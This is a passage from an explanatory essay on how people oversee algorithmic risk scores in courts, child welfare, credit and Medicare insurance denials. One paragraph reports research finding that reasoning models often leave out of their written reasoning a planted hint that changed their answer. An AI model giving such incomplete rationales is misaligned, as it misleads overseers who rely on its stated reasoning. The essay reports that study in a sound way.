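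The simplest repair is to assume that detained people would have behaved like released people with the same records. In the example, 40% of the 250 flagged detainees and about 8% of the 50 unflagged ones would have re-offended. That is 104 people, which gives an overall rate of 20.9% and implies that 196 of the 300 detentions prevented no re-offending. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It gives a single answer, whereas the data alone give a range. The assumption fails if judges acted on something that the data leave out. A judge might detain one defendant for threatening a witness in the corridor, which makes him riskier than his record suggests, and another for an annoying manner, which may not make him any riskier.

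*Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) takes a more cautious approach and calculates a range that allows for such hidden information. For example, if an analyst assumes that detained people would re-offend at one to two times the rate of released people with the same records, the overall rate is between 20.9% and 31.3%. The range shows uncertainty that a single figure would leave out, but the upper limit of two times is the analyst's judgment, and a critic could argue for a higher one.

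A cleverer method uses differences between judges. Suppose the court assigns cases at random and the judges so far have been strict. A lenient colleague gets another 1,000 defendants and releases 900, of whom 165 re-offend. Random assignment makes the two groups alike, apart from chance. Only 100 outcomes are now missing, so the re-offending rate if everyone were released must lie between 16.5% (165 of 1,000) and 26.5% (265 of 1,000), a range of 10 points instead of 30.

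The comparison also helps count mistakes. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judges would release, plus 200 more people, the 60 extra re-offenders are among those 200. The other 140 did not re-offend, so at least 140 of the strict judges' 300 detentions were unnecessary. A court would surely want to know this number, even though no one can identify the 140 people in advance.

These comparisons depend on a few assumptions. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) is one attempt to work out formally what they can establish. Defendants must be assigned to judges in a way that is close to random. The judges must affect re-offending only by releasing or detaining people, so the method goes wrong if the lenient judge also orders drug treatment. The count of 140 requires a stronger assumption, that the judges rank defendants in the same order.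 This is false if one judge is hard on drugs and easy on fraud while the lenient judge has the opposite habits. Comparing judges also can't show whether defendants whom no judge would release would re-offend. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release.

Another approach fills in missing outcomes when experts agree. If several decision-makers consistently reject a certain kind of case, the analyst records the outcome as bad. This makes sense when the experts know something the data don't include, but if they all share a prejudice, the filled-in outcomes would seem to confirm it.

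*Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) concludes that every method of filling in these outcomes depends on assumptions that nobody can verify. Releasing some flagged people at random would avoid most of these assumptions, but some of those released might commit crimes or miss court.

Even when outcomes are missing, an overseer can sometimes learn that a tool is worse than it needs to be, without learning how good it is. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, measure accuracy by the share of people a tool misclassifies and fairness by how similar the flag rates are in two groups. They then test whether any way of filling in the missing outcomes would make an existing tool one of the best available. If none would, they can construct a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and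 no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. This is useful under American employment law, where a hiring practice that disadvantages a protected group is unlawful if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer as well. The result is still theoretical, and applications to real data are in preparation.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose the court did have every outcome, and two models each classified 65% of its 1,000 defendants correctly. Each model would have made 350 mistakes. Despite having the same accuracy, the models could agree about every defendant, if they made the same mistakes, or disagree about 700 of them, if they had no mistakes in common.

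Models with similar accuracy can make different predictions about the same person, which is called model multiplicity. It comes from choices that look trivial, such as which records the developer sets aside for testing or which of two similar variables to keep. Marx, Calmon and Ustun measured it on ProPublica's COMPAS data in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2020). A model 1% less accurate than the best one gave the opposite prediction for more than 17% of people. Across all models within that margin, the choice of model could change the prediction for 44% of people.

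An overseer normally sees one model and doesn't know that an equally good one would have cleared the defendant. A different judge might also have cleared him, and multiplicity, the existence of equally good models that disagree, is no worse than that kind of luck. It may even be easier to deal with, since a developer can train a hundred models and report how many flag a person. A judge who learned that 52 of 100 models flagged a man would probably be somewhat suspicious of the flag. The judge would learn less from agreement between models, since the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge largely agreed and were still far off.

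### Simple models or explained ones

Several models can be about equally accurate, so one of them may be simple enough to read. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). She also objects to after-the-fact explanation, in which a second program tests a complex model from the outside and then lists the facts that seemed to matter. For example, the program may change the inputs slightly and record how the score changes.

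She mainly argues that an explanation that matched the model in every case would be the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the model nine times in ten, it misdescribes the model in the other tenth of cases, and the reader can't tell which ones. She also denies that high-stakes decisions need complex models when the data are a table of meaningful facts. Her example is a rule that predicts re-arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. On the Broward County data, this rule is about as accurate as COMPAS.

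Defenders of explanations reply that people often want less than an explanation of the whole model. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), propose telling a rejected borrower what would have changed the decision, such as a higher income. Such a statement can be exactly true of the model while leaving most of it out, so Rudin's main argument doesn't apply to it. It also lets the company keep its formula secret. Others point to images and text, for which nobody has found a short rule that performs as well as a large neural network. Refusing to use the network there could lead to deaths.

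Rudin seems to be right about court and welfare records. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find mixed evidence that machine learning predicts crime better than older methods, and suggest that a handful of facts such as age and criminal history may not contain many complicated patterns. Rudin's case is weaker for mammograms, but a doctor can order a biopsy and so needs the model's reasons less. A readable model lets a judge object that a rule counts juvenile offences or ignores ten years of good behaviour, but it doesn't supply the missing outcomes.

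### Do explanations help people to catch errors?

Both positions rest on the hope that a person who understands a model will notice when it goes wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). About 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, some seeing its weights and others only its output. Those who saw a simple, transparent model were better at anticipating its predictions. But they were no better at deciding when to follow it, and they were worse at correcting it when it made a large mistake about an unusual apartment. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted them. This result counts against Rudin as much as against her opponents, because participants were shown the weights of the real model.

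Wrong predictions seem to mislead professionals too. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A good model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with explanations, which were images of the X-ray areas the model had used. A deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. With explanations, it still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the small difference could have been chance.

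Explanations can reduce over-reliance on AI, but only when checking the explanation is easier than doing the task alone and people have a reason to check, according to a Stanford analysis cited in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results from five studies in which 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. A maze is nearly ideal for checking because anyone can trace the suggested route and see whether it runs into a wall. A list of the reasons for a re-offending score gives an overseer no such way to check the score.

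Explanations written by language models may be more persuasive because they read well. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues had 308 people answer factual questions with a language model's help. People relied more on the model's answers, right or wrong, when it added an explanation. They relied less on wrong answers when the response included sources or the explanation contradicted itself, which again gave them something to check.

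A fluent rationale may also leave out what produced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), put hints into test questions and examined the cases where a model changed its answer to follow the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Newer models may differ, but a caseworker who reads such a rationale cannot tell from the text whether it is complete.

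All the experiments with people used questions that already had answers, because the researchers needed to mark participants right or wrong. An overseer judging a score that predicts what will happen next year has a harder job, so these results probably overstate how much explanations help.

### The right to an explanation in the European Union

An Austrian mobile-phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and sent information that suggested her credit was very good. A court in Vienna appointed an expert, who thought she needed the personal data used, the formula, the value she got for each factor, and the cut-offs between values. So that she could verify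 these, he also wanted her to have a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

By contrast, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex they are, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is close to what Wachter and colleagues had proposed. Dun & Bradstreet must also explain why the real assessment differed from the one it described to CK.

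The ruling goes well beyond *Loomis* on secrecy. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to a court or regulator, which then decides how much the customer may see. The ruling does not allow Austria's general rule against access in such cases. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the Court's rulings bind other national courts facing a similar question.

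Such an explanation would help CK catch some errors in how the company made its prediction. If the company had used somebody else's address, she could prove it, although the Court places the right to check one's data in another part of the same article. A good explanation might also show her that the company had departed from its own procedure. She could also argue that the decision should not depend on a factor such as her age or neighbourhood.

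Even if CK paid every month, that would not show that the prediction itself was wrong. If the score meant that 20% of people with data like hers fail to pay, she would be one of the other 80%, and the score could still be accurate. Testing it would take the payment records of many similar customers, which she can't see and which leave out everyone the operator turned away. Even the expert's list would not have been enough, since it contained other people's scores but not whether they paid. CK's best evidence would be bank statements showing that she could afford €10 a month. The operator could have given her the contract against a small deposit and seen whether she paid, but the right to an explanation doesn't oblige it to.

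## What do people do when a model gives them a score?

The mobile-phone operator turned CK away because of an automated rating. In courts, hospitals and child-welfare offices, a person usually sees the score and then decides. Judges and caseworkers often reject their tools' recommendations, although critics often describe the person deciding as a rubber stamp. People in some experiments do follow bad advice, but the bigger problem seems to be that many judges and caseworkers reject the wrong recommendations.

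### Overriding often and overriding well

A reviewer over-relies on a model by following a wrong recommendation and under-relies on it by rejecting a correct one. An institution that leaves the final decision to a person hopes for selective reliance, in which the reviewer follows the model when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on an automated output and discount evidence against it. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) divides the resulting mistakes into omissions and commissions. A pilot makes an error of omission by missing a fault because no warning light came on. A doctor makes an error of commission by ordering an invasive test because the software recommended it, despite evidence in the patient's notes that it is unnecessary. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion. People who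 have seen an algorithm make mistakes tend to ignore it, sometimes even when they know that it makes fewer mistakes than they do.

An override rate alone can't show which tendency is at work. Suppose a model makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 100, a rate of 10%. If the first reviewer overrides exactly the 100 wrong ones, every final decision is right. If the second overrides 100 that were right, 200 final decisions are wrong.

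More generally, let a be the share of recommendations that are right, s the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and r the share of right recommendations that she overrides. Then

accuracy after review = a × (1 − r) + (1 − a) × s

and this is higher than a, the model's own accuracy, only if

s / r > a / (1 − a)

To improve on a model that is right 70% of the time, the reviewer has to be more than 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. If the model is right 90% of the time, she has to be more than nine times as likely. A better model is therefore harder for a person to improve on, and a good model and a good reviewer together may not be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

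But the formula counts every error equally, and some are much worse than others. Suppose a child-welfare model correctly assesses 900 of 1,000 referrals. In 10 of its 100 errors, it clears a child who is in serious danger. The other 90 are minor, such as a needless visit to a family. A reviewer overrides 100 recommendations, and all the new errors she makes are minor.

| | Referrals | Overridden | Errors after review |
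|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 900 | 60 | 60 |
| Model wrong, minor error | 90 | 32 | 58 |
| Model wrong, grave error | 10 | 8 | 2 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 120 |

The reviewer has raised the number of errors from 100 to 120, so accuracy has fallen from 90% to 88%. She is six times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, which is good but short of the nine times needed to keep accuracy from falling. But she has cut grave errors from 10 to 2 while adding 28 minor ones. If a grave error is more than three and a half times as bad as a minor one, the office is better off with her, and most people would think leaving a child in serious danger is far worse than that.

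No office could fill in this table for its own staff, because in many cases it never learns what would have happened. Researchers can fill it in in a laboratory, where they know the right answers.

### Laboratory experiments

In a 2019 experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi review, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people to predict what defendants would do, with or without a risk score. Participants who saw the score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but significantly less accurately than the algorithm. Seeing the score also reduced false positives for both black and white defendants, but its effect on predictions for high-risk defendants differed by race. In another 2019 experiment, by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction after seeing the algorithm's advice in only 7% of cases, which looks more like under-reliance than blind obedience.

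These results are typical. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual performances vary. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever had done better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

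The loss depended on who was better to start with. Where the AI system was the better performer, adding a person made the results worse than the system's own (g = −0.54). Where people were better, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). One team of researchers ran the same design on several tasks, and Vaccaro and colleagues use two of them as an illustration:

| Share of correct answers | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
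|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

When people overrode the model, accuracy fell by four percentage points in the hotel task but rose by 17 points in the bird task, where the model alone was equally accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves, while people who spot fake reviews barely better than chance can't easily tell which of the model's answers to doubt. For most people, predicting re-offending is probably closer to the hotel task.

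Comparison with the better performer is a demanding test, because the researchers know afterwards whether the person or the system did better, while an office choosing between them usually doesn't. Results also varied enormously between experiments, so a pooled figure poorly predicts results in any particular court or hospital. A standardised average also can't show whether people caught the few errors that mattered most.

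The problem also appears with newer models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers about generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53). In the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI again did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.35). The agents may have misread some papers, and the human checks were small, but the results follow the same pattern as the 2024 analysis even though the two sets of studies barely overlap.

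Most experiments use volunteers, but Agarwal and colleagues, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), had professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's predictions. The predictions did not reliably improve their performance, although information about the patient's history did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated the predictions as independent of their reading, although both were based on the same image. A doctor who makes this second mistake becomes too confident when a prediction matches her own reading, even if she gives the model too little weight.

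### What judges do with risk scores

Stevenson and Doleac (2018) use Kentucky and Virginia as case studies of what happens after a state gives its judges a risk tool. They stress that the effects depend on how judges use the tool. Many reformers had hoped the tools would reduce the number of people in jail.

Kentucky made risk assessment a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), studied more than a million criminal cases from before and after the change. Judges set bail differently, but they released only slightly more people, and the change faded as they returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities after accounting for regional trends. But De-Arteaga and colleagues cite another Kentucky study, by Alex Albright, which found that the gap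 between black and white defendants grew after the reform. Judges in whiter counties followed the tool more closely, and judges overrode low and moderate scores more often when the defendant was black.

Virginia also introduced risk scores in sentencing. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in imprisonment. An earlier version of the study reported that high-scoring defendants got longer sentences and low-scoring ones got shorter sentences, and that judges appeared to use the scores less over time. If automation bias had been growing, we would expect judges to have used them more.

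According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary, age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when the Virginia judges would depart from the recommendation. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences, while black defendants tended to get longer ones. Stevenson and Doleac think the pattern suggests that judges had aims besides preventing crime. Such aims could excuse leniency toward young offenders more easily than the racial difference. Youth raises most risk scores, but many judges also think it makes an offender less to blame. A judge who gives a young man a short sentence despite a high score may be under-relying on the tool, or she may agree with its prediction but think it should count for less. We would need to know her reasons to tell which.

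The best evidence on bail comes from the randomised trial of the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool recommended either cash bail or release on a signature (a signature bond), and the judge saw the recommendation in a random selection of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* analyses interim data on 1,891 cases. The researchers computed the recommendation in every case, so we can also see how often the judge's decision matched it when she had not seen it. The percentages below are calculated from the trial's counts.

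| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Tool recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |
| Tool recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |

The judge followed the tool in three cases out of four, but that doesn't show she was deferring to it, because she would have agreed with it in seven cases out of ten anyway. Seeing the recommendation raised agreement by about 6 percentage points, and even then she rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

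She got about the same share of cases wrong with the tool's recommendations as without them, whether the researchers counted missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. Since she did move towards the recommendations, those changes seem to have done about as much harm as good. An earlier analysis of the trial by Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the tool made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky. Both analyses used incomplete data from a single county, so they are weak evidence about judges elsewhere.

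The judge in Dane County was right to resist the tool, because it alone would have made more errors than she did. A large language model that the researchers tried in her place also did worse. Overrides look much less wise in another setting. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in an American city where judges often overrode an algorithm. The study used the random assignment of cases to judges to deal with the missing outcomes of jailed defendants. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have, and most did no better than if they had picked cases at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

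Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Angelova and colleagues collected extra details from the case files to find out what the successful judges knew. These judges were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved a violent charge against an adult. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a poor predictor of misconduct before trial. Both groups used information that the algorithm lacked, but only the successful judges chose useful information. The study covered 62 judges, so the successful tenth is about six people, and the finding is promising but tentative.

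Hiring managers seem to have a similar problem. Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication, described research on a job test that sorted applicants by colour, with green above yellow. A typical worker in these jobs stayed about three months. When recruiters passed over available greens to hire a yellow, the greens they later hired for other openings stayed about 8% longer than the yellow, or roughly an extra week. The more often managers went against the test, the sooner their recruits tended to leave. However, managers could have been choosing people who would work harder, since length of stay is only a stand-in for being good at the job.

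### When the score itself is wrong

None of the court studies can show whether a judge would notice a badly wrong score, but an accident in Allegheny County gives some idea. After the county introduced its child-welfare tool, a technical fault fed wrong information into some of the scores. For example, database queries returned zeros where a family had a record. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with what the screeners had seen. They studied 11,802 referrals, excluding those the law required the county to investigate.

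Dismissing a flag (a removal score of 18 or higher) required a supervisor's approval, as with the second version of the tool. Screeners investigated about 45% of referrals before and after the tool was introduced, but they shifted towards the riskier ones.

| Type of referral | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for a flag, before the tool | 58% |
| Correct score called for a flag, after the tool | 71% |
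| Screen showed a flag | 66% |
| Screen showed a flag by mistake | 57% |

Screeners rejected a third of the flags they saw, although doing so meant going to a supervisor. They were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a mistaken flag than a flag in general, but they still investigated most of the families the tool had flagged by mistake. Some of those families may have needed a visit anyway, since a correct score just below 18 is still high.

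The screeners were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the others. The social workers who visited these families opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low and for 15% of the rest. A child whose correct score called for a flag was as likely to be investigated as one with a flag on the screen, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. A county that let the software dismiss low-scoring calls automatically would have missed many of these children.

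This is the strongest field evidence that people can catch a model's grave errors, but these errors were unusually easy to catch. The screeners had heard the phone call, and they could open the county's database and find the records that the tool had misread. Most had learned to screen calls before the tool existed. The fault was already there when they made their decisions, so they could discover it or at least work around it, much as a second radiologist can look again at a mammogram. When a score rests on correct records and is wrong only because a family's life later takes an unexpected turn, a screener can't find the error in the database. De-Arteaga and colleagues measured whether screeners agreed with the correct score, not whether they knew which children would come to harm.

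### Do reviewers defer too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects on judges at most, and that the evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. They cite a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and re-offending after courts introduced risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They think the findings should reassure lawyers who fear automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds automation bias in several settings, but it covers general-purpose AI, such as language models, whereas most court tools add up a few points for age and criminal record. It is easier for a judge to disagree with a score than for a reader to find a mistake in several paragraphs of fluent text.

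How people respond to a score also depends on the task. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have mostly found automation bias in cockpits, control rooms and medical diagnosis, where there is a fact to discover, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do, such as which students will succeed or which defendants will miss court. One likely reason is that even an excellent forecast of behaviour is often visibly wrong, and people lose faith in an algorithm after seeing it fail. If so, the worry that people will rubber-stamp a model's output may fit detection better than prediction. This is only a tendency, though, and studies of diagnosis have found both problems. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model misled hospital clinicians, but the radiologists in Agarwal's study gave their model too little weight.

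Time pressure is another possible explanation. Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the work is demanding and the system seems authoritative, as when a pathologist has to classify hundreds of bone-marrow cells with approved software. The essay offers no new data, but earlier studies that De-Arteaga and colleagues review also link time pressure and complex tasks to over-reliance. Time pressure can't be the whole explanation, though, because bail hearings are often short too and judges still override their tools.

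Experienced people have something to compare the score with. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI advice of different quality. Those with the lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, and the more experienced recruiters drove this effect. He concludes that a worse model may sometimes produce better decisions because it keeps people attentive. Gitau worries that, over time, a pathologist who lets the software handle the routine cells may lose the skill needed to correct it. Experience also doesn't guarantee good overrides. The judges in Angelova's study were confident in their own judgment, but for most of them that confidence was misplaced.

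De-Arteaga and colleagues cite evidence that people who must answer for their decisions show less automation bias, which may help explain why judges, many of whom face elections, are independent-minded. But accountability also gives a judge reason to think about blame. Newspapers will name her if she releases a man who then kills someone, while nobody can prove that a man she jailed would have done nothing, because no one can observe what would have happened had she released him.

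A recommendation to release gives a judge some protection from blame. Albright compared bail decisions with and without such recommendations and found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. The results fit the idea that the recommendation made a mistake less damaging to the judge. By the same logic, a high score makes release riskier for her career, whatever she thinks of the score. She may then follow the tool without believing it. This looks like automation bias, but the cause is career risk, so a better explanation of the score would not change it.

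Institutional rules can also discourage people from rejecting a score. In Allegheny, a supervisor must approve each dismissal, which makes following a flag easier than rejecting one. The rise from 58% to 71% probably comes partly from this rule and partly from the information in the score, but both were introduced at the same time, so the data can't separate their effects. Removing the rule would not necessarily improve decisions, because it would also make it easier for screeners to reject correct flags.

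Dyevre and Shahvaroughi are right that judges don't simply obey a model's recommendations. Their evidence is weaker on whether judges over-rely on them, because it is based on how often judges override them. A judge who rejects 30% of recommendations could still be accepting many bad ones and rejecting good ones. To find out, researchers would have to show officials wrong scores and see which ones they corrected. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that nobody could ethically run such an experiment on real reports of child abuse. Researchers therefore have to wait for accidents like Allegheny's, and few agencies are willing to publicise theirs.

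## Why does human review fall behind when decisions are automated at scale?

The Allegheny screeners who caught wrong scores had heard the phone call and could look the family up in the county's files. Such checks take time, and a computer produces flags much faster than an office can hire people to review them. The model in the opening example flagged 10,700 of 100,000 people. A careful thirty-minute review of each flag would take 5,350 hours, and a quick six-minute review would take 1,070. If a full-time reviewer spends 1,600 hours a year on cases, the office needs three or four people for the careful reviews and less than one for the quick ones.

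The budget usually comes first, though. An office has a certain number of reviewers, and the depth of review follows from that:

minutes per flag = reviewers × yearly hours each × 60 / yearly flags

A single reviewer gets about nine minutes per flag. If her managers lower the threshold for flagging cases and the number of flags doubles, she can still override the model, but she has only four and a half minutes to find a reason to.

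An office with 1,070 hours could also spend thirty minutes on a fifth of the flags and leave the rest unreviewed. Which is better depends on what a reviewer can find in six minutes. A quick look at every flag is worthwhile if she might notice that a criminal record belongs to someone else with the same name. If she has to telephone a doctor and wait for an answer, six minutes will achieve very little. Either way, nobody looks for the 200 people the model missed, who are among the 89,300 without a flag. Spending six minutes on each of those would take another 8,930 hours.

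Automation could give reviewers more time for hard cases by handling the easy ones, provided the institution keeps its reviewers and lets them slow down. Two American health insurers face lawsuits alleging that they did nearly the opposite.

### Case managers and the 1% target

UnitedHealth Group, the largest health insurer in the United States, owns naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. Many of these patients have Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's insurance for older people. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, compares each patient with six million earlier patients and estimates how many days she will spend in a nursing home.

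Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a health news site, investigated the program in 2023 articles reprinted on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. They quote Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, on a problem with its target variable, how long earlier patients stayed. That depended partly on whether patients had family to help them and could afford to pay, so it is a poor guide to how long they needed to stay.

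A naviHealth case manager collects the patient's records, runs the program and decides whether to press for more care. Only a company doctor can refuse payment, so a person makes every denial.

According to internal documents that Ross and Herman obtained, naviHealth told case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the program had projected. In 2023 it cut the margin to less than 1%. The target applied to a case manager's patients as a group. If the program projected a total of 100 days for ten patients, their combined stays had to differ from that by less than one day.

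One case manager had 27 patients, including a man in his eighties with a broken shoulder, heart failure and kidney disease, for whom the program estimated a 17-day stay. If all 27 had the same estimate, their stays would total 459 days. The old target's 3% margin would allow almost 14 extra days across the group, and the 2023 target's 1% margin would allow fewer than five. A case manager who thought one patient needed another week could fit it in under the old target, but under the 2023 target another patient would have to leave early. Some patients did leave early because they went back to hospital or chose to recover at home, and the 2023 target counted those short stays, which left slightly more room for longer ones.

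The same case manager's list had recently reached 40 patients. In a 40-hour week, that leaves an hour for each one, including the paperwork, the meetings and the calls to the family. Former case managers said missing the target could get them disciplined or fired. naviHealth dismissed Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, in 2023. She said the reasons included her length-of-stay numbers and late paperwork, and she blamed her caseload for the delays in paperwork.

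UnitedHealth disputes this account. It told STAT that the 1% target used company-wide data, was one of several performance measures and did not apply to any individual patient's care. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) states that only doctors refuse coverage, and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict. The company has about 2,000 of these case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, and about 122 doctors to decide the cases they refer.

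But the memorandum also acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help set the dates for reviewing whether a patient still qualifies, although they make the final decision on the schedule. A doctor can therefore judge every case on its merits and still review one on day 17 because the program estimated 17 days. In at least one recorded case, a doctor used the estimate itself. In 2019, before UnitedHealth bought naviHealth, the program predicted that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would be ready to leave in 16.6 days. Ross and Herman found that a naviHealth medical director cited this estimate when asserting that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. Her insurer, which was not UnitedHealth, stopped paying on day 17, when she still couldn't dress herself. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision speculative and ruled that the insurer owed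 her for over three weeks of treatment.

### The lawsuit and its 90% figure

The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealthcare hit with class action over alleged use of AI* reported the families' claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate". According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, that figure is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and the complaint alleges that only about 0.2% of patients appealed.

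If patients appeal 200 of 100,000 denials and win 180 of those appeals, we know very little about the other 99,800 denials. Patients with a strong case or a persistent relative are more likely to appeal, so the 90% success rate probably overstates the error rate for denials in general. The 0.2% appeal rate is doubtful too. Rogin of PBS News reported the same rate for more than 49 million insurance denials in 2021, but HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that Medicare Advantage patients appealed about 12% of the 3.2 million requests for advance approval that insurers refused in 2023, and won more than 80% of those appeals.

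If we treat every reversed refusal as a mistake and every upheld one as correct, at least 10% of all the refusals were mistakes, and the share could be as high as 98%. This is the selective labels problem again, because we find out whether a refusal was a mistake only if the patient appeals. Federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed refusals of nursing-home stays ended in approval, compared with 97% for naviHealth's. Both rates are alarming, but we can learn little about nH Predict from the two-point difference.

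In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides the state laws behind it. He let the plaintiffs pursue their contract claims because UnitedHealth had promised in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. In its *Order* (2026) of March 9, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to hand over documents about nH Predict's design and goals, the case managers' performance reviews and pay, and the work of its internal AI Review Board, but not the source code or data. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth to manage care, along with nH Predict, in 2019. UnitedHealth adopted both at the same time, so we can't tell from the increase how much each contributed.

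UnitedHealth Group denies the central allegations in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, and points out that the court has not certified a class, so the plaintiffs do not yet represent anyone else. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for certification and set December 6, 2027 as the date by which the case should be ready for trial. Those dates may slip, because on September 1 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) extended a deadline for expert evidence and asked both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines.

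### 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna, another large insurer, uses a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". It is a list of tests and treatments with the illnesses for which Cigna considers each one necessary, and it doesn't predict anything. When a doctor bills for a test and the patient's diagnosis isn't on the list for it, the claim goes to a Cigna doctor to sign the denial.

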